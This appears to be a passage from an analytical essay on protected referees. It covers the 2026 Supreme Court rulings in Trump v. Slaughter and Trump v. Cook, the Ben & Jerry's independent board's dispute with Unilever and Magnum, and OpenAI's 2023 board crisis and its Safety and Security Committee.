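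President Franklin Roosevelt had fired an earlier commissioner, William Humphrey, in much the same way. Humphrey died before his claim for lost pay reached the Supreme Court. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC's work was mostly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", so the president did not need full control over the people doing it. Congress set up many other commissions on that understanding.

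The Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that Article II gives executive power to the president, who cannot carry out the laws alone and needs other officers to act for him. Roberts concluded that the president can be responsible for those officers only if he is free to dismiss them. He cited a 1789 debate in the first Congress and *Myers*, a 1926 case about a fired postmaster, as support.

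The remaining question was whether the FTC exercises executive power. It writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, under about 80 statutes. Roberts thought these powers were plainly executive. Slaughter argued that Congress had long relied on *Humphrey's Executor* to create agencies insulated from the president, and Roberts replied that this was "precisely the problem".

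Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that people in the founding period held a much wider range of views than the majority admitted. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) also describes her warning of "chaos" for lower courts, which must now work out whether the ruling reaches tax judges, junior officials and civil servants.

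Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about the consequences. Congress gave these agencies broad powers on the understanding that they would be independent. The Court ended that independence but left the powers in place, and the president now controls them. Congress would probably need a majority large enough to override a veto to take them back.

### *Trump v. Cook*

Roberts also wrote the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), for a 5–4 majority. The government had argued that courts could not review the president's finding of cause, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness would count as cause, and that a court could not keep a governor in office while the case went on. Roberts rejected all three because accepting any of them would turn for-cause protection into something close to employment at will.

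Roberts found the government's definition of "cause" too loose and Cook's too strict. She had argued for a short list of grounds, such as neglect of duty, that excluded private conduct before taking office. Roberts set a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A court should ask whether the accusation shows unfitness for the post or is an excuse to find a "more congenial" replacement.

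His reason for a high threshold is close to the idea of anticipatory accommodation. If any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, he wrote, governors would know it, and that would affect what they said and how they voted. Courts therefore have to protect governors whom the president has not yet threatened.

The Court decided the case on a narrow ground. Under precedents from 1901 and 1903, an official with a fixed term and protection against dismissal must have notice and a chance to respond. Cook was entitled at least to an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline, none of which Trump's social media post provided.

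The ruling left open whether Trump may remove Cook, whether the mortgage allegation is true, whether it would be sufficient cause, and exactly what "cause" means. It also allowed Trump to try again to remove her with a proper procedure.

The four dissenters had different objections. Clarence Thomas thought apparent mortgage fraud was sufficient cause for removal, that the statute required no hearing, and that the Constitution lets the president fire governors at will in any case. Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, complained that the Court had stalled the case for nine months and then answered hard questions on a thin record. He would have addressed only the district judge's two reasons, and he considered both wrong.

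Amy Coney Barrett also objected that the Court had decided too much. The government had deliberately not challenged the Fed's for-cause clause, yet the majority upheld it in a few paragraphs. The district judge's order barred Cook's removal on the "grounds" in Trump's August letter. Barrett read this to mean that Trump could not fire Cook for mortgage fraud even after a full trial, while the majority read the order as blocking only the letter itself.

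### Why the Fed kept its protection

| | Federal Trade Commission | Federal Reserve Board |
|---|---|---|
| Term | 7 years | 14 years |
| Grounds for dismissal | "Inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" | "For cause" |
| Reason the president gave | His administration's priorities | Alleged false statements on mortgage applications |
| Did the government challenge the clause? | Yes | No |
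| Result | Clause unconstitutional | Clause upheld; Cook stays while the case continues |

The wording of the two removal clauses cannot explain the difference. The FTC's clause was, if anything, stricter, because it listed specific failings as grounds for removal. Cook asked the Court to read a similar list into the Fed's clause, and the Court refused.

*Slaughter* laid down a general rule that an agency enforcing the law against private parties exercises executive power and must answer to the president, and the Fed regulates private banks. Barrett, who had joined the majority in that case, put the problem most directly when she asked, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?"

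The majority in *Trump v. Cook* relied mainly on history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and private shareholders chose most or all of their directors. Roberts placed the Fed in that tradition. Thomas replied that the early banks had no governmental powers and did not officially set monetary policy, and that the Fed's designers had copied Germany's Reichsbank. Roberts conceded that the Fed is more powerful than the early banks but thought the principle was the same.

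The directors of the First and Second Banks were largely safe from dismissal, but only for as long as the banks existed. Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank's in 1832. Congress could likewise abolish the Fed's protection today, as Roberts acknowledged.

Roberts also considered the Fed's job. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's fear that the mere "suspicion" of political control would ruin a national bank's credit, which is an early version of the commitment problem. He declined to say that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy, so the exception seems to depend partly on what the Fed does. But short-term political pressure could damage other agencies' work too, and Sotomayor asked why monetary policy alone should qualify.

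Some justices also wrote openly of their fear of economic damage. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that leaving the Fed's status uncertain could cause "turmoil in the U.S. and world economies". He also worried that a president might try to dismiss several governors at once. Roberts did not want to "sow doubt" about such an important institution. Alito answered that a narrow ruling against Cook would not have done so, because nobody had challenged the Fed's clause.

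The majority bases the Fed's exception on history and uses monetary policy to help define its limits. The economic danger best explains why the Court decided a constitutional question that the government had not raised. The opinions do not establish whether five justices would have found the history convincing if less had been at stake. In Turkey, investors punished Erdoğan's government after it dismissed a central bank governor, and the prospect of a similar reaction in the United States gave judges a reason to protect the Fed in advance.

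Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson would protect both bodies, Thomas would protect neither, and the other three left the Fed's constitutional status open. Five justices support the exception for the Fed, but three of them reject the general rule.

### The agencies that are now exposed

*Slaughter* struck down only the FTC's removal clause, but dozens of other bodies have similar clauses, which the Congressional Research Service now considers on "precarious legal footing". DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rulings, lists several bodies that the dissenters thought the president could now control.

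| Agency | What it does | Protection against dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Enforces competition and consumer law | Struck down in June 2026 |
| National Labor Relations Board | Handles disputes over unions and labour rights | An appeals court ruled against it in December 2025 |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | Hears appeals from federal employees | Lost in the same ruling, which the Supreme Court declined to review |
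| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Licenses and inspects nuclear reactors | Still in statute, but vulnerable |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Acts against unsafe products | Still in statute, but vulnerable |
| Chemical Safety Board | Investigates chemical accidents | Still in statute, but vulnerable |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Regulates interstate electricity and gas | Still in statute, but vulnerable |

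Three of these are safety regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a licence to a reactor it considers unsafe, and its commissioners may now have to consider whether they will be fired for refusing. Trump had already fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The Chemical Safety Board may have a somewhat better legal argument than the others, because it mainly investigates and makes recommendations, whereas Roberts's examples of executive power were rules, judgments and lawsuits.

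The FTC case also shows that statutory protection can end without being repealed, because it depends on courts to enforce it. Congress never withdrew the commissioners' protection, but the Supreme Court changed its position and stopped enforcing it. Presidents nominate the justices, so the overseen party can influence its own enforcer over several appointments.

Congress still has some ways to limit the president's control. The Congressional Research Service suggests taking powers back from the agencies, or requiring a minimum number of members or a supermajority before an agency can act. On a commission divided between the parties, a supermajority rule could give the minority a veto. But a president who can fire commissioners at will could fire the one who objects. The rule would therefore work best if the agency could not act with that seat empty, though this might leave the agency unable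 to act at all.

### The second attempt to remove Cook

The administration dropped its appeal in July 2026. In August the White House notified Cook that Trump was again considering removing her and demanded a response, according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook after Supreme Court* (2026). On 9 October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" to question her in private at the White House and publish a transcript. Roberts's opinion uses the same phrase for a committee that President William Howard Taft convened before firing two officials, which Roberts cited as an example of more procedure than the law requires.

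Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased", but in early November the two sides agreed to ask the district judge to pause the lawsuit. The White House moved the hearing from 5 November to 14 December. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) reports that Cook will not attend as things stand. On 20 November, almost 15 months after Trump's letter of dismissal, she was still giving speeches as a governor.

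Refusing to attend is risky for Cook because the government can argue that she turned down a chance to respond. She can reply that a hearing is not a real chance if the president has already made up his mind. If Trump fires her again, the courts may have to decide whether statements made on a mortgage application before she joined the Fed are grounds for removing a governor, a question the Supreme Court avoided in June.

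## Ben & Jerry's independent board: a referee protected by contract

A statute protects Lisa Cook, and Congress could repeal it. The independent board of Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker, relied instead on a contract that the company's owner could not change alone.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and mixed business with political campaigning. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To win the bid, Unilever agreed that a largely independent board would permanently oversee the brand's social mission. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said of the deal, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

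### What the contract gave the board

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the terms governing Ben & Jerry's board and treats the company as a warning to AI developers. Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats, one with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine and elected their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to.

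The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could block the chief executive's decisions on new products, product standards, marketing and the use of the trademark if a majority of the board reasonably found them inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever controlled finance, operations and everything else, and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board in good faith. All the staff reported to the chief executive, so the board had nobody to carry out its own decisions.

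The merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order against any breach and stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage. It was much less clear who could sue the company's only shareholder in the company's name, and no judge answered that question until 2026.

For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says that it objected and that Unilever kept the plant open.

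### The decision on Israel

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and he also supplied Israeli settlements in the West Bank. On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that sales in the "Occupied Palestinian Territory" were inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew Zinger's licence at the end of 2022.

The first override came the same day, when the chief executive added a sentence saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board had not agreed to this, and it told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position. Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they live, so the company may not have been able to stop sales in the settlements while staying in Israel.

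Fried and Reiter doubt that the board had authority over the matter. The contract tied it to the company's "historical" mission, which they read as covering sustainability, charity and farming, and the company's articles called that mission "nonpartisan". The directors' side describes a broader history. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) lists campaigns before the merger on Cold War spending, the Gulf War and LGBTQ+ rights.

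More than 30 US states had laws against dealing with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million in Unilever shares. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the states' total at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of Unilever's market value of about $150 billion.

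The fall in the share price was larger but harder to attribute to the boycott. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a short period that July, when it also published disappointing results. Gioino gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but doesn't separate the effect of the boycott from that of Unilever's other troubles.

The activist investor Nelson Peltz bought into Unilever, advised its chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott, and joined Unilever's board in July 2022. Jope announced his retirement two months later, though he had also made a failed bid for a large consumer health business. A judge later threw out a lawsuit by investors who said Unilever had been slow to tell them about the boycott, according to JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*.

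### How the owners got around the board

Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the Israeli business permanently, with the Hebrew and Arabic trademarks. This overrode the board's decision, and also bypassed the board in future because there was no longer a licence for it to refuse.

The board sued on 5 July, after the sale had closed. Despite the clause in the merger agreement, a judge declined to intervene in August because the board had not shown irreparable harm. The inspectors general lost their request for reinstatement on the same ground three years later.

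In a settlement that December, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and give $5 million to human rights groups, but Zinger kept the business. Anuradha Mittal, the board's chair, would choose the groups, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. In a later amendment, Unilever also promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. When Mittal chose two groups that supported boycotting Israel, Unilever refused consent, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable.

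The board sued again in November 2024. The table lists the main steps that Unilever and Magnum, its successor as owner, took from 2022 on. The two sides describe several of these steps very differently.

| Date | What the owner did | Method | The owner's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Transferred the Israeli business to Zinger | Override and bypass | It was settling a lawsuit |
| 2023–2025 | Blocked statements on Gaza and Trump, according to the board | Override | It denies censorship |
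| March 2025 | Ousted the chief executive without proper consultation, according to the board | Bypass | He resigned voluntarily |
| June 2025 | Stopped funding the company's charitable foundation | Withholding | The trustees resisted an audit |
| December 2025 | Spun off the ice cream business | None: the board got a new owner | It wanted to regain shareholders' confidence |
| December 2025 | Changed who could serve on the board | Removal, through a rule change | It was applying ordinary governance standards |
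| August 2026 | Announced three new independent directors | Possibly compliant appointment | It was following the merger agreement |

The chief executive, David Stever, held one of Unilever's own seats on the board. Ben & Jerry's claimed that Unilever sacked him over the brand's social activism (Prakash, 2025, *Unilever hit ‘new levels of oppressiveness,’ Ben & Jerry’s claims*). If that is right, Unilever was punishing its own appointee for cooperating with the referee.

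The spin-off that created The Magnum Ice Cream Company, based in Amsterdam, left the contract in place but probably weakened the deterrent against overriding the board. Fried and Reiter point out that Magnum is less prominent than Unilever, so a fight with the board would do it less damage, and it might be freer to act.

Under the contract, Magnum could not dismiss independent directors without a request from their colleagues, so it changed the bylaws to set a nine-year limit on board service, including years already served. That disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors had to sign Magnum's code of conduct but resigned instead. By late January 2026, only the two company appointees were left.

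Magnum also accused Mittal of serious misconduct, CFO Brew (2026) reported. In September it called her "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Whoever is right, the contract was flawed because it gave the owner no way to remove a director for misconduct unless the director's colleagues asked for it.

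### The August 2026 ruling and the new board

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the board's ten claims and part of an eighth. Stempel (2026) reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that the independent directors have no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over missed settlement payments.

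Castel acknowledged that the clauses giving the board authority "are in tension with" those limiting its power to sue (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). The directors had argued that such a reading would make their rights "illusory", because they would depend on Unilever policing itself. King argues that contracts bind because courts stand outside both parties, but this requires that both parties can get into court. Here the right to sue belonged largely to Ben & Jerry's, whose chief executive Unilever appointed.

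Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte as new independent directors. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that they have backgrounds in civil rights, economic equity and free speech, which doesn't suggest that they will be docile. But the contract let independent directors choose their successors, and none of the previous ones remained to do so. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the company had added the three improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

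The company also plans to replace the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which joined the lawsuit after its funding stopped. The foundation said in July that its operations were at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation, according to Harvey (2026), *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*.

### Fried and Reiter's case for a removable referee

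Fried and Reiter conclude that companies should be wary of giving referees this much protection. They argue that "mission guardians", their term for people who can put a company's mission before its investors, may do too much as well as too little, though the usual worry is that they will give way to commercial pressure. A social mission is too open-ended for a company to reward people for achieving it, and if guardians appoint themselves, investors cannot dismiss those who pursue it badly.

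Fried and Reiter argue that the guardians at Ben & Jerry's caused "double trouble" by harming Unilever's investors and defeating their own purpose, because Zinger ended up with permanent ownership in place of a licence that could expire. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 board, which fired the chief executive and took him back within days.

Fried and Reiter's remedy is a "kill switch" like the one at Anthropic, where a large enough majority of shareholders can end the trust that elects most of the board. They expect guardians who fear the switch to moderate their demands, so investors would rarely have to use it. This is anticipatory accommodation, which they, like Lohmann, count as a merit.

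The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses. Its evidence from Ben & Jerry's could also support nearly the opposite conclusion. Unilever could not dismiss the directors, but it could transfer the Israeli business without their approval. If a court had enforced the board's veto of the transfer, the 2021 decision might have stood, though Unilever's investors might have lost more. The law review article *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) likewise argues that the structure leaves the mission exposed to an unchecked parent company.

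The directors' defeat was also partial. Zinger did not get the English trademarks, and the board won promises of money for Palestinian farmers. Fried and Reiter count the promised payments as a further cost to Unilever.

The paper considers whether Magnum's removal of directors shows that they were accountable all along. It answers that the legality of the removals was in dispute, and that for more than four years everyone had treated the directors as unaccountable. Castel's later ruling makes the directors look less secure than the paper assumes.

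### Would the referee back down when it mattered?

A referee that restrains itself to keep its authority may be weakest when the stakes are highest. Fried and Reiter reply that investors are unlikely to oppose guardians strongly when humanity really is at risk, and that any who did might fear public criticism or government intervention. On this view, the switch mainly threatens guardians who behave unreasonably.

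The switch works if investors can recognise the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that guardians want to intervene ten times and are right five times. If investors tolerate four of the justified interventions and one of the mistaken ones, the switch prevents four mistakes and blocks one good decision. If they look only at the expense and tolerate one of each, it still prevents four mistakes but blocks four good decisions. That might be acceptable for an ice cream brand, but with a dangerous technology, blocking one justified intervention could do more harm than all the mistaken ones together.

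Public criticism also deters investors only from using the switch openly. If guardians back down in private, the public has nothing to criticise. Fried and Reiter accept that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little.

Fried and Reiter also study only three firms. They exclude companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling foundations depend on the companies' profits and so have little reason to fight investors. Of the three firms, only Anthropic has a kill switch. Fried and Reiter say they don't know why Anthropic has avoided a public crisis, but they are confident that the switch makes one less likely.

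Anthropic's lack of a crisis so far proves little, by a rough calculation. Ben & Jerry's board lasted about 21 years before its public crisis and OpenAI's arrangement about four, which makes two crises in 25 combined years. At that rate, a firm with no kill switch would still have a nearly 80% chance of getting through its first three years without a crisis.

Fried and Reiter's more practical argument doesn't depend on this comparison. In a shorter summary of their paper, they expect any companies that install guardians in future to include a kill switch. A removable referee may therefore be the only kind that most companies will accept voluntarily. In the full paper, Fried and Reiter warn regulators that such a referee would be much less able to protect society.

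## OpenAI: from the 2023 board to the Safety and Security Committee

The board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, once had the power to fire the chief executive, which Ben & Jerry's directors never had. It fired him in November 2023, but five days later he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, with a cap on investors' earnings, and kept it under the nonprofit board's control. The directors had no duty to investors, only to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. The subsidiary warned investors in writing that the mission came before profit and that they might think of their money as a kind of donation. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about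 $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

The directors also chose their own successors, so neither managers nor investors could lawfully remove them.

### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had backgrounds in AI policy and technology.

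On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders told Altman on a video call that he was fired. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman; he resigned that day. Microsoft learned of the firing minutes before the public did.

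On Saturday investors and executives pressed the directors to change their minds. The chief operating officer told staff that the firing had nothing to do with wrongdoing or the company's safety practices, which left employees with no explanation for it. Sutskever later testified in a deposition that the directors also discussed a merger that weekend with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees.

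Altman went to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. Murati wanted him back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft with colleagues from OpenAI to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday employees published a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the firing.

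Late on Tuesday the two sides announced a deal, and on Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a law firm investigated the firing for the new board. The firm attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required it.

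### Why legal authority was not enough

No court overruled the directors, and nobody disputed their right to fire Altman. But the company's value lay mostly in its staff, who could leave. Microsoft had money for their salaries, the computers they needed and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, they might have controlled a company with almost no employees.

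The staff sided with Altman partly because many were loyal to him and many expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. His firing put that deal in doubt, and the directors had given the staff almost no reason to support the firing. Unlike the audiences Lohmann describes, which punish a politician for interfering with an institution, the staff punished the referee, OpenAI's board.

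More of the directors' case came out later. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The firing came up again in spring 2026, at the trial of a 2024 lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission and sought Altman's removal. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Both had signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

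Piedmont Exedra reported on a day of testimony in which a director who had voted to fire Altman, a former safety employee and an expert on nonprofits each suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. Musk's side had called them to make that case, and Altman testified to rebut the criticism of his leadership. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May.

The testimony makes the firing look less impulsive than it did at the time. It also makes the directors' silence look more damaging, because they apparently had specific complaints from two of the company's most senior people and published none of them. Fried and Reiter count 2023 as a case of guardians defeating their own purpose. Alternatively, the directors may have handled a defensible decision badly. A fuller explanation might have kept some staff on their side, though it wouldn't have changed the share sale or Microsoft's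 offer.

### From an advisory committee to an independent one

The new board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, two weeks after Sutskever left the company. OpenAI (2024) named Taylor as its chair and D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman as members. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and one of its members, Altman, was the chief executive whose decisions it was reviewing.

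After a 90-day review, OpenAI turned the SSC into an "independent Board oversight committee" (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Altman and Taylor left it. Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became chair, and The Decoder lists D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. The committee could now delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved. It was independent in that none of its members worked for OpenAI, but all four still sat on the company's board.

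### What the attorneys general obtained

The failed firing also set off an effort to change OpenAI's structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional company that could raise far more money. But as a charity, it answered to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it is based. In October 2025 both agreed not to object to a restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI.

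The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares that lets its board appoint and remove the company's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the terms that matter most for safety:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
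- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security.
- The SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The SSC's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly get.

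The committee has explicit power to halt a release, but it is less clear whether it could also halt a training run or stop staff from using a model inside the company. Its remit covers "model development and deployment", so the approval right may extend that far. The answer depends on the contract and a September 2024 board resolution, neither of which OpenAI has published.

### Who can change the committee

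The memorandum made Kolter the chair at the time of the restructuring but does not fix anyone's term. The full board decides who serves, as with most board committees. The SSC could therefore be weakened mainly through the nonprofit's board.

| Change | Who decides | What California's attorney general is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the committee's members | The nonprofit's board | Nothing specified |
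| Altering the committee's authority | The nonprofit's board | Advance notice of any material change |
| Amending the contract behind its approval right | The nonprofit and the company | A prompt copy of any material amendment |
| Changing the company's mission | The company, with the nonprofit's written approval | 21 days' notice |
| Ending the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the company's directors | The company, with the nonprofit's written approval | 21 days' notice |
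| Ending the memorandum | The nonprofit and the attorney general jointly | A veto |

The overlap between the nonprofit's board and the company's weakens this arrangement. In early September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had opposed the restructuring. Altman sits on both. If the SSC blocked a profitable release, the directors who could replace its members would be nearly the same people who had hoped to sell the product.

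Both attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap between the two boards. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a commitment that, within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the company's board. Ten months later, OpenAI had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

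On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He fulfils the Delaware condition if he stays off the company's board. California's wording is narrower. It requires one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which, read literally, means someone who was already a director in October 2025.

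Christiano's appointment may also protect the committee, because many people in the field would notice if someone with his views on AI risk resigned in protest or lost his seat. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 15% within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. The prospect of his departure would make overriding the committee more damaging to OpenAI, but only in disputes serious enough for him to leave over.

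### An outside enforcer with its own right to sue

Ben & Jerry's directors lost much of their case because the contract did not let them sue in the company's name. California's attorney general does not have this problem because he is a party to the memorandum. A San Francisco court has jurisdiction over disputes, and Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* notes that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court.

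The promise is also firmer than the notice rule for inspectors general. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the SSC's authority, but it has agreed too that the SSC "will continue to have" the power to halt releases. If OpenAI gave notice and then abolished that power, the attorney general could still argue that it had broken the agreement.

He can only act on problems he knows about, though. He is entitled to meet members of the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior company staff every quarter. He could also agree to weaker terms. Jesse Fried told Gioino he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement should the structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

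Even OpenAI's critics disagreed about the deal. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called it contrary to the charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's 2023 firing of Sam Altman is arguably an exception, but it hardly helps the case for nonprofit control, since he was reinstated within days.

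### The staff behind the committee

The SSC's members are part-time directors who depend on others to test models, read the results and tell them what went wrong. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company, although it has hired people to give away money. Under the restructuring terms, the company must supply the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. But that board, which has to make the demand, is made up almost entirely of company directors.

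In practice the committee relies on the company's own safety teams, which OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised.

| Team | What it worked on | What happened | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much more capable than people | Dissolved in May 2024, after both its leaders left | It was integrating the work across its research |
| AGI Readiness | Whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | Dissolved in October 2024, as its leader left | Its members moved to other teams |
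| Mission Alignment | Explaining the mission to staff and the public | Dissolved in February 2026 | Routine reorganisation |
| Preparedness | Catastrophic risks and ways to contain them | Reportedly dissolved in July 2026 | It denies dissolving the team |

Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Sutskever, gave a different account of that team's end. When he left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

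*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company also merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the Preparedness team's work among existing groups and called this streamlining before a sale of shares to the public. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and described separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Constantin was concerned that no single team now had the whole picture.

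OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, but Kolter testified at the Musk trial that other teams had taken up some of their research and that about 200 people worked on safety at the company, according to Lopatto and Field. None of these teams could veto a release, but a named team with a public remit is easier for outsiders to follow than 200 people spread across a company, and its leader has more standing to complain to the committee.

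### Two formal requests for delay

The best public evidence that the SSC has used its power is a few sentences of Kolter's sworn testimony on 12 May 2026. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, accepted this as evidence that OpenAI was complying with the commitment on halting releases.

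OpenAI has not disclosed which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. The testimony would fit either a week's wait for one more test or a three-month wait for a redesign. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for delays the company can easily accept, which would be anticipatory accommodation. Even so, the committee has made two formal requests for delay, which is more than most safety bodies inside AI companies can cite.

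OpenAI must also publish an annual report on its mission, and the first was due around October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked the company to disclose in that report when and how the SSC had required changes or delayed models.

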